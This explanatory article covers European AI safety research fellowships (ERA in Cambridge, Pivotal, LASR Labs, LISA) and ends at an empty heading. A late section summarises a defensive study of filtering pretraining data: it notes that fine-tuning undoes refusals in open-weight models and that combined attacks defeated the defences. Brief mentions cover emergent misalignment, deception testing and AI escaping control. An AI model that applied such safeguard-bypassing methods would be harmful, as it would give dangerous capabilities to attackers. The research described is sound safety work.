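# Summer research fellowships on existential risk and AI safety in Cambridge, London and Switzerland

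## What these fellowships are and how they began

A research fellowship on existential risk or AI safety is a paid, full-time placement, usually two to three months long, in which someone early in their career does a research project guided by an experienced researcher. It does not lead to a degree or come with a university post. The organisers are mostly small non-profits. They bring the fellows to one city, help with living costs and provide an office, so that people who might otherwise have worked alone can work alongside others with the same interest. The main European programmes are ERA in Cambridge, Pivotal and LASR Labs in London, and the fellowships at two research institutes, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the Center on Long-Term Risk. ERA and Pivotal grew out of "existential risk initiatives", a type of university-centred group that began at Stanford in 2020 and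 reached Cambridge and Switzerland a year later.

### What the fellows study

Existential risks are events that could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential, according to *FLI June 2021 Newsletter* (Gilgallon, 2021), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds work on such risks. Stephen Luby, the Stanford epidemiologist who co-founded the first of the initiatives, did not count COVID-19 as an existential risk. He told The Stanford Daily that the worst cases short of extinction would be those in which people lose their science and art with no hope of recovery (*Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats*, 2020). Several programmes prefer the looser term "global catastrophic risk", which includes any threat to civilisation as a whole. A typical early project at Stanford studied the "nuclear hotline", the direct line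 between the leaders of nuclear powers. *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, a recommendation to donors by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, lists this project.

Most fellows now work on AI, in one of three areas. The first is technical AI safety, which is research on making AI systems behave as intended and testing whether they do. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Research Fellowship* page lists a past fellow, Anders Woodruff, who studied how aesthetic preferences can cause "emergent misalignment", in which training a language model on a narrow set of examples makes it behave badly in unrelated situations.

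AI governance is research on the laws, institutions and policies that shape how people build and use AI. Jia Yuan Loke, on the same list, wrote case studies of self-governance as a way to reduce risks from technology. Governments need this sort of evidence when they decide whether to trust an industry's promises. Technical AI governance lies between the two, as technical work that serves a rule or an agreement. A fellow in this area might design a way for an inspector to check, without seeing a model, how much computing power a data centre used to train it.

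### From application to paper

An applicant's written application may matter more than the interview. According to ERA's *Hiring Retrospective*, staff choosing the 2023 fellows weighted the application against the interview at five to three because the application was much longer. They accepted 31 people, about 5% of applicants. LASR Labs, whose fellows write technical papers in teams, gives applicants a skills assessment as well as an interview, and sends offers in November for its January round.

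She then needs a research question and someone to guide her, and how she gets them depends on the programme. The first Stanford applicants had to find a mentor and write a proposal before they applied. ERA let its 2023 fellows choose from a list of proposed projects or bring their own, and work alone or in a group. At LASR Labs, she would spend "week 0" reading and criticising several candidate projects before stating her preferences, and the staff would then put her in a team of three or four under one supervisor. The reasoning is that two equally well-executed projects can differ enormously in importance, so newcomers need to practise choosing projects as well as carrying them out.

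The middle weeks are fairly ordinary research. The fellow runs experiments or reads, gets stuck, and brings what she has to her mentor, typically once a week. On its *SERI Summer Fellowship* page, for instance, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative promises weekly advising. Since mentors usually have full-time jobs elsewhere, some programmes also employ research managers to help with project scope and career plans. Pivotal Research offered its 2024 fellows both.

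At the end, fellows give a talk to the rest of the group, hand in a paper or, in some programmes, do both. LASR Labs requires each team to write a paper and submit it as a preprint or to a workshop or conference. The fellows' work listed by the Center on Long-Term Risk includes both posts on online forums and workshop papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Fellows might then get a few months' extension to finish the work, start a doctorate, or apply for jobs, using the paper to show that they can do research. Others carry on working with their supervisors. LASR Labs names the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, among the places where its alumni now work.

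### From Stanford to Cambridge and Switzerland

The Stanford initiative began with a course. Luby wrote to Paul Edwards, a scholar of computing and climate change whom he had never met, to ask if he wanted to teach a class on preventing human extinction. Edwards agreed at once. By spring 2020 the course was in its second year and had about 100 students, who studied climate change, nuclear war, plagues and uncontrollable AI.

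The interest surprised Luby and drew attention from outside the university. He told The Stanford Daily that someone from effective altruism got in touch, as did Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to work out how to do the most good, and it steers many students towards careers it considers important. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who ran the movement's Stanford group, had time to spare for the project and helped design the summer programme. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity in the same movement, that he had been running the group on a grant since September 2019.

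The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) launched on 15 May 2020, according to its entry on the EA Forum, effective altruism's discussion site. It planned to use Open Philanthropy funding to pay undergraduates $7,500 each for 10 to 20 summer projects. Far more students applied than it could fund. Climate change was the most common subject in their proposals, though AI has since become the dominant one.

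The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), then a research centre at Oxford, ran a European forerunner of these fellowships in 2020. It was a six-week remote programme for 27 people, from undergraduates to postdocs, chosen from about 300 applicants. FHI did not repeat it in 2021, though its researchers co-hosted Stanford's summer fellowship.

Luby spoke of students who took catastrophic risks seriously but had no way to build the skills to work on them. Founders Pledge said academia had no established interdisciplinary field on the subject, and therefore no supply of trained experts. It also quoted Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher, who said doctoral students put off such work because academic disciplines tend to regard very applied questions as intellectually undemanding. A paid summer with a mentor helps because students can try the subject before committing to a thesis on it. Founders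 Pledge acknowledged a weakness in the plan, which is that an undergraduate who discovers the subject at Stanford may not be able to act on it for many years, and by then SERI will be one influence among several.

Founders Pledge also expected imitators, reasoning that administrators at prestigious universities watch what their peers do. Imitators soon appeared, but they were organisers and students rather than administrators. The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) started in April 2021 as a project at the University of Cambridge. In the same month the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker within effective altruism, paid out a grant to Naomi Nederlof of EA Geneva for a six-week summer programme for up to ten students. This became the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI), which the EA Forum's *Swiss Existential Risk Initiative* entry lists as a project of Effective Altruism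 Switzerland. Stanford's SERI set out to "foster engagement from students and professors", and CHERI's stated aim uses the same phrase with "researchers" added.

The best record of a funder's reasoning at the time is Ozzie Gooen's assessment of the Swiss grant in the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report. He thought the programme was small enough to be manageable and EA Geneva was experienced enough to run it. He worried that it still needed more advisors, and that the best students at Swiss universities might go to Stanford's programme or another one that took applicants from anywhere. Summer projects of this kind often did not seem directly useful to him, but he valued them as a sign of what a student might do later. He decided in favour of the grant because he had heard that FHI's programme was good but too small, and because he thought that if the Swiss version worked,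 people in other cities with active effective altruism groups could copy it.

By December 2022, at least five organisations had names ending in "-ERI", which caused confusion. When the Cambridge fellowship split off from CERI that month, it called itself ERA and gave this confusion as one reason for choosing a different name.

### The main funder

Open Philanthropy, which paid for Stanford's first stipends, changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. It is the main funder of these programmes. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving has helped the couple give away over $4 billion to causes ranging from malaria vaccines to farm animal welfare. In announcing the change, Coefficient Giving (2025) wrote that it has funded AI safety since 2015. It has recently begun to raise money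 from other donors too.

Open Philanthropy made a grant to the Stanford professors in December 2019, five months before SERI became public, and followed it with $1.5 million over two years. According to the EA Forum entry on ERA, it then funded the Cambridge fellowship under both of the fellowship's names.

This concentration makes it hard to find an outside opinion on whether the early programmes were a good idea. Founders Pledge relied on Open Philanthropy's research when it recommended SERI, and disclosed that Open Philanthropy had given it unrelated grants. Gooen recognised the problem when the Long-Term Future Fund gave SERI $60,000. Open Philanthropy wanted SERI to have more than one funder, but a second funder adds little if it defers to the first, and Gooen noted how easy deferring would be. He mostly consulted people close to the Stanford group, whose glowing reviews may well have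 been right but were not disinterested.

### A shared office in London

In September 2023 the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) opened an office for people who work on AI safety. *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*, by Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, gives the founders' reasons for choosing London. They argued that it was the only place outside the San Francisco Bay Area where all the major AI companies had offices, and that it had many capable engineers and researchers who could not or would not move to California because of visas or family. They also pointed out that the British government had just hosted the first international summit on AI safety and set up the institute that is now UK AISI. Finally, they considered Britain's immigration rules more favourable than America's for programmes that recruit worldwide. LASR Labs, for example, brings in fellows from abroad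 under the Government Authorised Exchange visa route.

LISA's founders wanted to support people who had finished training programmes but couldn't find jobs, because there were more of them than there were openings. Researchers who carry on alone tend to get less done, and an office could keep these people together while they looked for collaborators or started something of their own.

LISA's first tenants included Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. LISA has since housed LASR Labs, Pivotal, ARENA (a course in the engineering skills that safety research needs) and part of MATS (the large mentored programme based in Berkeley). In its latest call for applicants, LASR Labs also mentions the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI.

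For a fellowship with a handful of staff, the arrangement takes care of desks, lunches, meeting rooms, and help with immigration and accommodation. It also helps attract speakers, who are more likely to come for a whole building than for one small cohort. Fellows can also consult knowledgeable people nearby. Joseph Miller, a research engineer, says in LISA's *Testimonials Visiting Researchers* that he could put his questions directly to someone whose paper he was trying to build on. Fox and colleagues also had smaller favours in mind, such as help installing software or ten minutes from someone willing to criticise an idea. These benefits are plausible, but LISA selected the testimonials itself, and they don't measure how much better fellows do there than they would in an ordinary rented office.

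### Beyond the summer

The early programmes ran in summer because their fellows were students. More than 60% of the Cambridge fellows in 2022 were undergraduates, who would have struggled to leave for ten weeks during term. Programmes still aimed at students have kept the summer schedule. SERI offered ten-week summer projects again in 2026, according to the notice *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative Summer Fellowship* from CISAC, the Stanford centre that houses it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's fellowship also usually begins in June or July.

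Not all of these fellowships still take place in summer. The next round of LASR Labs runs full-time and in person from 11 January to 9 April 2027, which rules out most people with lectures to attend. Its past participants include undergraduates, but also engineers with a decade at Google and physicists with doctorates, who can attend as easily in January as in July. A programme that does not depend on the university vacation can also run more than once a year.

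The rounds below illustrate how the European programmes have moved and grown longer. Their subjects have also narrowed over the same period. CERI invited work on existential risks in general, and CHERI on global catastrophic risks, with a leaning towards governance. Pivotal's 2024 round covered technical AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity, while LASR Labs takes only technical work on AI.

| Round | Programme | Place | Length |
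|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2020 | FHI | Remote | 6 weeks |
| Summer 2021 | CHERI's first round, as planned in the grant from the Long-Term Future Fund | Switzerland | 6 weeks |
| July to September 2022 | CERI | Cambridge | 10 weeks |
| July to August 2023 | ERA, successor to the CERI fellowship | Cambridge | 8 weeks |
| July to August 2023 | CHERI | Geneva | 8 weeks |
| July to August 2024 | Pivotal Research, the new name of CHERI | London | 9 weeks |
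| January to April 2027 | LASR Labs | London | 13 weeks |

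## Cambridge: from a student initiative to the ERA fellowship

The Cambridge fellowship has run every summer since 2021. Nandini Shiralkar, a student at Trinity College, founded it during the pandemic as the main project of the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI). For three years it took people who wanted to work on AI, pandemics, nuclear war or climate change. In 2024 its organisers, by then called ERA, limited it to AI. They have written frankly about their reasoning and mistakes in a series of long posts, mostly about the 2023 round, but these are the organisers' own account.

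### The first two summers

CERI put the fellows' closing talks from 2021 and 2022 on YouTube. Shiralkar (2023), in *Introducing the Insights of an ERA Forum Sequence*, expected the total number of fellows to pass 60 by the end of that summer. Since 31 of them were in the 2023 round, the first two rounds must have had about 30 fellows in total.

In 2022 CERI offered each fellow £5,600 for ten weeks, with a free room in a Cambridge college, food, travel and a desk in the city centre. Applicants could choose AI safety, biosecurity, nuclear risk or extreme climate change. CERI's *Miscellaneous & Meta X-Risk Overview* describes a fifth stream for worthwhile projects that fitted none of these.

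CERI wrote that an incredibly successful project would slightly reduce the chance of extinction or permanent collapse, and it listed the fellows' own learning as a secondary goal. This was ambitious for a ten-week project, usually by an undergraduate. A year later, the emphasis had shifted towards the fellows' development. According to Trinity College, Cambridge's *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship programme* (2023), publishing was not the main aim, and Shiralkar hoped above all that the fellows would become better researchers and form a community.

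Several of the 2022 fellows had mentors at the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which describes their projects. Hanna Pálya and Oscar Delaney studied how companies that make DNA to order can check that a customer isn't assembling a dangerous pathogen. They compared checking orders against a list of known sequences with using machine learning to predict what a sequence does. They also wrote a policy briefing. Peter Rautenbach studied the risks of nuclear powers building machine learning into their early warning systems, where a false alarm might affect a decision in a crisis. Catherine Brewer used past changes in state surveillance to predict how AI might alter it over the next 15 years.

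### Leaving the student group

By late 2022 CERI had several projects, some run by students and others by a mixture of students and full-time organisers. In December the fellowship split from CERI and became ERA, the Existential Risk Alliance, while CERI went back to being a student group with local events. Shiralkar chose a new name partly because similar names had caused confusion, and partly so that she could run the programme in another city if that looked useful. Chris Leong, commenting on the ERA announcement, would have kept "Cambridge" in the name for its prestige. Shiralkar thought the flexibility mattered more, but she still called the 2023 round the ERA Cambridge Fellowship.

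The university does not run the fellowship, though the name can suggest that it does. In 2023 ERA was a fiscally sponsored project of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within effective altruism. In fiscal sponsorship, an established non-profit acts as the legal home of a smaller one. ERA raised its own money, mainly from Open Philanthropy, and hired its own staff. It said that its cooperation with the university and its ties to the local effective altruism group helped it find an office and accommodation.

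The university's research centres mostly contribute people. Four researchers then at CSER gave most of the talks in the two-day workshop that opened the 2023 round. ERA's three named partners in 2024 were CSER, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Krueger AI Safety Lab, which is part of the university's engineering department. ERA's base, the Meridian Office, also houses the Cambridge AI Safety Hub and various independent projects. C2D3, a data science centre at the university, advertises the summer 2026 round in its notice *ERA*. A fellow might therefore have a Cambridge academic as her mentor and hear several more speak in her first week, but ERA selects and pays her and provides her desk.

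### Choosing the 2023 fellows

In its first recruitment round under the new name, ERA received 631 applications from 556 people, some of whom applied in more than one subject. A little under half of the applications, 294, were for the two AI streams (167 for governance and 127 for technical work). There were 100 for climate change, 96 for biosecurity and 51 for nuclear risk, and most of the rest were for miscellaneous projects.

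Staff invited 80 applicants to interviews of about half an hour and asked everyone in a given subject the same questions. They had planned for about 20 places, but the applications were better than expected, so they accepted 31 people and let some take part remotely. Trinity's article describes all 31 as coming to Cambridge, while ERA's review of the summer mentions bringing together 24 researchers, which may be the number who attended in person. The fellows included 16 men and 13 women. Ten came from the United States, nine from Britain, and no more than two from any other country.

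ERA had already heard that its application form was too long. In December 2022 a commenter called Rina wrote that CERI had received 650 applications for 24 places, and that she knew people who had spent over five hours on theirs and got no feedback on what was missing. Moritz von Knebel, who had applied himself and later worked for ERA, disagreed that the time was wasted. He replied that having to turn a vague idea into a proposal had been useful to him, and would have been even if CERI had rejected him.

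For 2023, ERA asked applicants to spend no more than two hours on the application form. The 17 fellows who answered a later survey had spent 6.8 hours on average, and one had spent 20. ERA called the two-hour limit unrealistic and its own mistake. If every applicant had taken as long as these fellows, they would have spent nearly 3,800 hours in total, or about two years of full-time work for one person. The real figure is probably lower, because successful applicants may well have spent longer on the form than the rest. ERA proposed a slightly shorter form, an honest warning about how long it takes, and perhaps a second written stage for applicants it was seriously considering.

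The organisers also thought they had been unclear about whom the programme was for. Several applicants were under 18, which would have made it legally difficult for ERA to hire them, and ERA considered several others overqualified. Another mistake was to mark each application as a whole, because an evaluator who enjoys the first answer may go easy on the second, and two evaluators may have different standards. ERA wanted the same person to mark a given question for every applicant. It also planned to start earlier, to leave more time for visas, and to practise its interviews on colleagues first. Some rejected applicants thought ERA had never replied, because its rejection email contained so many links to other opportunities that spam filters caught it.

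Joseph Lemien, another commenter, questioned whether ERA needed interviews. The organisers had found only a moderate correlation between written and interview scores, and took this as a reason to keep both. Lemien pointed out that they had interviewed only the people with the best written scores. Those scores differed little from one another, so their correlation with interview scores would look weaker than it would across all the applicants. ERA could perhaps have chosen much the same people without interviewing them. It matters more which score better predicts good research, but ERA could not have known this when it published the figures in early August, because the fellows were still in the middle of their projects.

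ERA had also decided not to ask applicants what they would do with the summer if it turned them down, because it feared they would make their alternatives sound worse than they were. But it recognised that a place makes the most difference to someone who has nothing comparable to go to, and that without asking, it could not tell who that was.

### How the programme is meant to work

In 2023, ERA set out its theory of change, which explains how its activities should reduce existential risk. ERA recruits promising people early in their careers, teaches them about the field, gives them a research project to build their skills, and introduces them to established researchers. It expects some of them to find that the work suits them and stay, giving the field more researchers who do better work and so lower the risk.

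Each step could fail, so ERA wrote down eight assumptions and stated how confident it was in each.

| Assumption | ERA's confidence | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| There is a demand for this kind of fellowship | High | Conversations with funders and other organisers; more than 600 applicants |
| ERA has the money, staff and premises to run it | High | Two earlier rounds; ties to the university |
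| Fellows are ready to learn | High | 81% named learning as a top priority in a survey before the programme |
| Existential risk projects suit the fellows | Medium | ERA matches mentors to fellows individually |
| Doing research helps people judge whether it suits them | Medium | Fellows in 2022 valued this highly; studies of internships mostly agree |
| Meeting people leads to collaboration | High | Fellows in 2022 valued networking most; studies of scientists' networks |
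| Researchers and policymakers will make time for fellows | Medium | The range of speakers who agreed to come |
| Fellows stay in the field afterwards | Low | Few alumni had finished their degrees, and ERA had little data on them |

Some of the high ratings are hard to justify from the evidence beside them. More than 600 people wanted a paid summer in Cambridge, but this doesn't establish that the field was short of junior researchers. Fellows who say networking was the best part of their summer may not go on to work with the people they met. ERA explained that its one "low" rating reflected missing data more than real doubt. But the assumption it rated low is the one that matters most to a funder, because a fellow who learns a great deal and then leaves the field has not added to it.

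ERA deliberately left off the list the assumption that more and better research reduces existential risk at all. It acknowledged that people dispute this and recommended several of the critics. The value of everything else on the list depends on the answer, but the question is too large for a post about a summer programme.

In ERA's theory, fellows choose their own questions, which distinguishes it from a general argument for training. ERA believes a young field needs people who can decide what deserves study, as well as carry out research. Fellows therefore begin by proposing a topic, develop it into a proposal with a research manager, and then make a detailed plan with a mentor. ERA wanted its alumni to "lead the discourse rather than simply following it". A beginner who chooses the question could spend eight weeks on a bad one. ERA relied on the mentor to prevent this, and had only medium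 confidence in its assumption that the projects would suit the fellows.

ERA also described what failure would look like, such as fellows being put off the field by the programme itself or finishing without the skills or contacts they came for. But it saw a problem with judging its own success, because it could count a fellow as a success whether she went into existential risk research or decided, after testing the career, that it did not suit her. ERA asked its readers how it could tell real success from "simply rationalising all positive outcomes". One reader, an impact consultant, thought the document was among the best of the 20 or more they had dealt with, and suggested investigating which features of the programme cause the results, such as its length, its location or the way it matches mentors.

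ERA's review, published after the summer, tests part of the theory. ERA organised 34 events with speakers in eight weeks, along with several discussion groups. The speakers included Eric Drexler of the Future of Humanity Institute, who spoke on building advanced AI as a set of separate services, and Rose Gottemoeller (listed under NATO in ERA's programme), who spoke on negotiation. ERA invited both members and critics of effective altruism. It told the fellows in writing that it had no official position on most questions and that they were free to challenge anyone.

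ERA's fellows rated their satisfaction with the knowledge they had gained at an average of 8.4 out of 10, but with the research skills they had gained at only 7.1. The lower score is disappointing for a research fellowship. ERA attributed it to the projects having too little in common. Someone working on the mathematics of AI agents needs different methods from someone analysing treaties, and a workshop that suits both will probably be vague. Fellows with broad questions got more out of the talks than those with narrow ones.

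The organisers had planned to move from teaching to networking over the weeks, but this mostly didn't happen. Fellows wanted to get on with their research, and many of the people they might have met were away in August. The most common complaint about the events was late notice. One fellow rated their quality 9 and their organisation 2. In future, ERA planned earlier scheduling, more training in research methods and more chances to meet people.

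ERA also wanted to share its talks more widely. Visitors from other programmes, including the Swiss one, had joined some sessions without making them worse, and many of the talks were online and cost almost nothing. ERA doubted that outsiders would gain as much from the talks as fellows, who could discuss and develop the ideas during the fellowship. That seems likely, and it fits many fellows' view that one another's company was the most important part of the summer.

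### Dropping everything except AI

ERA invited only AI projects in its call for the 2024 round. It suggested four kinds of risk, taken from a report by the Center for AI Safety: malicious use, competitive races, accidents within organisations, and AI systems that escape control. In a short note at the end, ERA explained that it had made this change to direct its resources towards "an increasingly capable emerging technology", and it referred people with other interests to a summer fellowship at the University of Chicago.

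More than half of the applications a year earlier had been for other subjects, and two former staff members asked in the comments for a better explanation. One of them, von Knebel, who had managed the AI governance fellows, wrote that AI was already an emerging technology in 2023 and asked what had changed.

ERA answered that Cambridge had exceptional people working on AI, and that ERA now had partnerships with the Leverhulme Centre and the Krueger lab. It said the Meridian Office was full of AI safety projects, which made it easy to find mentors and research managers. It also cited its alumni, since four of the six whose stories it had published were working on AI safety. In ERA's view, a beginner can have real influence in AI organisations more easily than in established fields such as nuclear policy or climate change.

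Von Knebel was not persuaded by either part. He pointed out that the research centres had been there for years, and that if a good partner nearby is a reason to choose a subject, CSER was a reason to keep all the subjects. He thought the AI fellows had done well partly because there were more of them and partly because they were older, some with several years of work experience. AI jobs had also multiplied in the meantime. He was proud of what his fellows had gone on to do and had moved towards AI safety in his own work, but he didn't think ERA could use their success to support its argument.

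The other critic had managed the climate fellows and made a similar case with numbers. Only seven people had ever held a climate fellowship, and perhaps three of them had been free to take a job for more than three months, which is too few to compare success rates. In one of the non-AI streams, 75% of the 2022 fellows had since found jobs or doctoral places working on risks from AI, so even by ERA's own measure the other streams were not clearly behind. This critic also thought that London might suit a programme on AI governance better, since Cambridge's strength was that people working on different risks talked to each other. Rautenbach's project on AI in nuclear early warning is an example of what such contact can produce.

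These objections seem right to me on the evidence ERA offered, though they don't make the decision wrong.

 

The former climate manager gave a stronger argument for the switch than ERA had. AI safety has far more junior jobs than work on other existential risks, so fellows who train for it are more likely to use their training. But the manager also thought that many AI fellows might have got the same jobs without ERA, or taken jobs that someone almost as good would otherwise have filled. Fellows in some other subjects had often come from outside the field, and so perhaps owed ERA more. On balance the manager leaned towards the switch, without much certainty. Settling the question would require comparing fellows of similar experience across subjects and following the applicants whom ERA rejected.

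Biosecurity has since returned in a narrower form. In the summer of 2026, ERA ran a separate fellowship on AI and biosecurity on the same dates as the main one. The main fellowship has no separate track for nuclear war or climate change.

### The summer 2026 and January 2027 rounds

ERA now runs two rounds a year. In 2026, an eight-week winter round began in February and a ten-week summer round ran from 6 July to 11 September. The next round runs from 18 January to 26 March 2027, and Reuben (2026), in *Apply to the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship 2027*, gave 13 September 2026 as the application deadline.

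Both ten-week rounds have the same three tracks: technical AI safety, AI governance and technical AI governance. According to ERA's *About the Fellowship*, fellows in the January round will receive £10,000, help with visas, travel expenses and meals during working hours. ERA's *Advancing the research, talent and organisations for mitigating risks from frontier AI* also lists lodging and a budget for computing power. Because *About the Fellowship* doesn't list lodging, applicants who need a room in Cambridge may want to ask about it.

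ERA's current selection process reflects some of the lessons of 2023. The application form consists of short essay questions and should take about two hours, although the same estimate proved very wrong before. About a fifth of applicants are interviewed. The most promising then have a second, shorter interview, and ERA contacts their referees at that stage. ERA helps fellows develop their projects and matches them with mentors only after it has made its offers.

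ERA's intended applicants have also changed. In 2022, most fellows were undergraduates. ERA still accepts anyone over 18, but now says the programme is especially useful to researchers at any stage, professionals from fields such as law, security or economics, and people who want to redirect their existing research towards AI.

On an ordinary day, a fellow works on her project in the office, has lunch with the other fellows, and may attend a workshop or call her mentor. ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists two requirements: speaking at a closing symposium and submitting written work, such as a policy brief, a technical report or documented code. The strongest fellows can stay for six months or more as paid Research Scholars. This is a substantial extension, since the fellowship's ten weeks are short for a project that the fellow has to devise herself.

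### One project: "Deep Ignorance"

In August 2025 Kyle O'Brien, partly funded by the ERA fellowship, published the paper "Deep Ignorance" with colleagues at the University of Oxford, UK AISI and EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains and releases language models. The paper is about open-weight models, whose developers publish the learned parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download and alter them.

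Developers usually make a model safe late in its training, by teaching it to refuse dangerous requests. The dangerous knowledge stays in the weights, and someone who has downloaded them can undo the refusals with a little extra training. O'Brien and his colleagues asked whether a developer could keep the knowledge out by removing the relevant texts before training.

To find out, they trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without the texts that the team's filters had linked to biological threats. The team then tested the models on questions about such threats, and on unrelated subjects to see whether the filtering had done any other damage. Multiple-choice tests can mislead because a model may guess well without having learned the subject. On the standard set of questions, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The team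 therefore also used a version without the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

O'Brien (2026) reports in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that the filtered models did little better than chance on the biological questions and about as well as the unfiltered models on everything else. The team then attacked the filtered models by training them further on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. Their scores rose but stayed well below those of the unfiltered models, and the filtering held up much better than existing safeguards.

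Filtering did not help when someone put the missing information into the prompt. Adding a second method, which disrupts a model's internal processing when it deals with a forbidden subject, made this workaround harder. None of the defences withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied documents. Stephen Casper of UK AISI, a co-author, said in the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly available AI models performing dangerous* (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. The rise in scores suggests that this claim was too strong.

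In ERA's *Alumni outcomes*, an unnamed 2025 fellow, presumably O'Brien, credits the programme with a large effect on the paper and on how the team publicised it. Advice from a research manager, speakers and other fellows had persuaded the fellow to focus on bringing the work to the attention of people at the leading AI companies.

ERA had little time to contribute anything else. Its 2025 round began on 29 June, and Oxford announced the paper on 12 August, just over six weeks later. Training several models from scratch and then attacking them takes time, so much of the work was probably under way before the fellowship began. The original idea came from Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, and in its announcement Oxford named only itself, EleutherAI and UK AISI as the institutions behind the research. ERA seems to have paid part of O'Brien's living costs and helped with the final stages and the publicity.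 O'Brien is also a sympathetic source on ERA, having later advertised its winter 2026 round as "our" programme.

By the autumn of 2026 O'Brien had doubts about the paper's message. He worried that companies were treating filtering as a complete solution for open-weight models, and that he had described it too favorably. In 2025 he had played down the danger of supplying a model with documents, arguing that an attacker who could find them could read them without the model's help. He now thought this was poor foresight, because AI systems had become capable of doing much of the work themselves. He found them a tremendous help even with programming he already knew how to do. One commenter replied that the worry was misplaced because companies that use filtering as marketing tend to release poor models anyway. O'Brien disagreed and pointed to the Chinese company Moonshot, which had advertised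 its filtering and whose new model he thought too capable to dismiss.

His second thoughts make it harder to judge how much credit ERA deserves. The advice he seems to have valued most was about reaching the companies, and if the paper made filtering look safer than it is, good publicity will have spread that impression along with the findings.

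## From Switzerland to London: CHERI and the Pivotal fellowship

The Swiss fellowship began in the same summer as the Cambridge one, and its subjects have narrowed in much the same way. CHERI ran it for three summers, then became Pivotal Research in 2024 and moved the fellowship to London. It has since grown to two rounds a year on AI safety and, in 2026, a separate one on defence against biological threats. Pivotal used to choose fellows before finding them mentors, as ERA still does, but since mid-2025 its applicants have normally applied to work with a particular mentor.

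### Three summers in Switzerland

The Long-Term Future Fund's first grant to CHERI, a project of Effective Altruism Switzerland, was $34,064. If that covered the whole cost for ten students, it came to about $3,400 each, less than half of what Stanford had offered its undergraduates in stipends alone.

Before the fellowship moved to London, Ozzie Gooen wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's report on the grant that EA Geneva had introduced a surprising number of notable researchers to longtermism, the view that the long-run future should count heavily in today's decisions. He added that they typically then left Geneva, largely because the organisations working on such questions were elsewhere.

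Gooen had doubted that Switzerland had enough promising students who would not go to a better-known programme. CHERI at first took only students at Swiss universities and Swiss students abroad. But by the summer, other programmes were full, and more people from abroad wanted places than the organisers had expected. CHERI seems to have opened the round to applicants from the rest of Europe, including Britain, and other programmes sent it four students they had no room for.

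CHERI told these four they could come but might not be paid. The fund then made a second grant, of $11,094, for their stipends, some staff hours and a retreat. Asya Bergal, who wrote the entry on CHERI in *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021), explained the grant by saying there might be too few summer places for students who could turn out to be very strong researchers. She was unsure how good CHERI's programme was because it was so new. But she thought some students would learn a good deal in any reasonably structured research setting, and she feared that mixing paid and unpaid students would be bad for the group.

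Bergal's argument gives only modest support to CHERI in particular, since most of it would apply to any supervised summer programme with spare desks. The second grant did not settle Gooen's doubt either. It showed that more students wanted a place than the existing programmes could take, but some of the extra demand came from outside Switzerland.

By 2023 CHERI was using its location to attract fellows. CHERI (2023) invited them to Geneva from 3 July to 27 August and was particularly keen on governance projects because it had close connections with policy organisations. It also expected to take several people with technical questions. Gooen had described Geneva as one of the top two United Nations hubs, and much of the local effective altruists' work was connected with the UN. A fellow studying how governments warn one another about an outbreak, for example, could hope to meet people there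 who handled such warnings.

CHERI also made applying fairly quick. The first stage was a few short tasks, which it expected to take 60 to 90 minutes, and the second was a 20-minute interview. It planned to send decisions 12 days after the deadline, and sooner to anyone who needed an earlier answer. Its time estimate may have been as optimistic as ERA's that spring, but CHERI asked for less writing than ERA did.

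Geneva is the only certain venue. The 2021 fellows probably met there too, since EA Geneva organised the first round, but the grant report lists no venue. It is unclear where CHERI held the 2022 round.

### Leaving Geneva

The organisers changed CHERI's name to Pivotal in the spring of 2024 because their work was no longer confined to Switzerland. Naomi Nederlof, who had directed CHERI, became an adviser. Tobias Häberli, previously CHERI's programme director, and Tilman Räuker, who had managed technical AI safety fellows at ERA, took over as co-directors. The new name also distinguished the organisation from the many other "-ERIs", though a commenter immediately pointed out that effective altruism already had another Pivotal.

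A reader called Oscar asked why the fellowship was moving. He could see that London had more projects on existential risk, which would help fellows meet people and find mentors. But the fellowship would also face more competition there and be less distinct from ERA and MATS, and mainland Europe already had fewer programmes of this kind.

Pivotal Research largely agreed with him about the advantages and disadvantages, and said the main reason was that few people in Switzerland worked on global catastrophic risks. It had also learned from running fellowships outside the established centres that fellowships were not a good way to build a new centre. A fellowship lasts a season, and little keeps people in the city afterwards.

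This is disappointing, given Gooen's hope that other cities would copy a successful Swiss programme. After three summers, the organisers had run into much the same problem he had noticed in Geneva beforehand, which was that a summer programme can introduce people to a field but can't give them jobs afterwards.

Pivotal expected fellows and mentors to meet mostly online in either city, so it thought the move would make little difference to mentoring. The benefit had to come from the other people at LISA. In moving, Pivotal lost its easy access to Geneva's policy organisations. A new fellowship place also adds less to what is already available in Britain than it would in Switzerland. Whether the move was worthwhile depends on how much fellows gained from the people around them in each city, and for this Pivotal cited its general experience rather than figures.

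Only the fellowship moved, and Pivotal said it was considering other projects outside the main centres. Its two 2026 AI safety fellowships and its new biodefence fellowship all took place in London. It is unclear from Pivotal's announcements whether another organisation runs a comparable residential programme in Zurich this year, so a student who wants to stay in Switzerland would have to ask locally.

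### Choosing the mentor first

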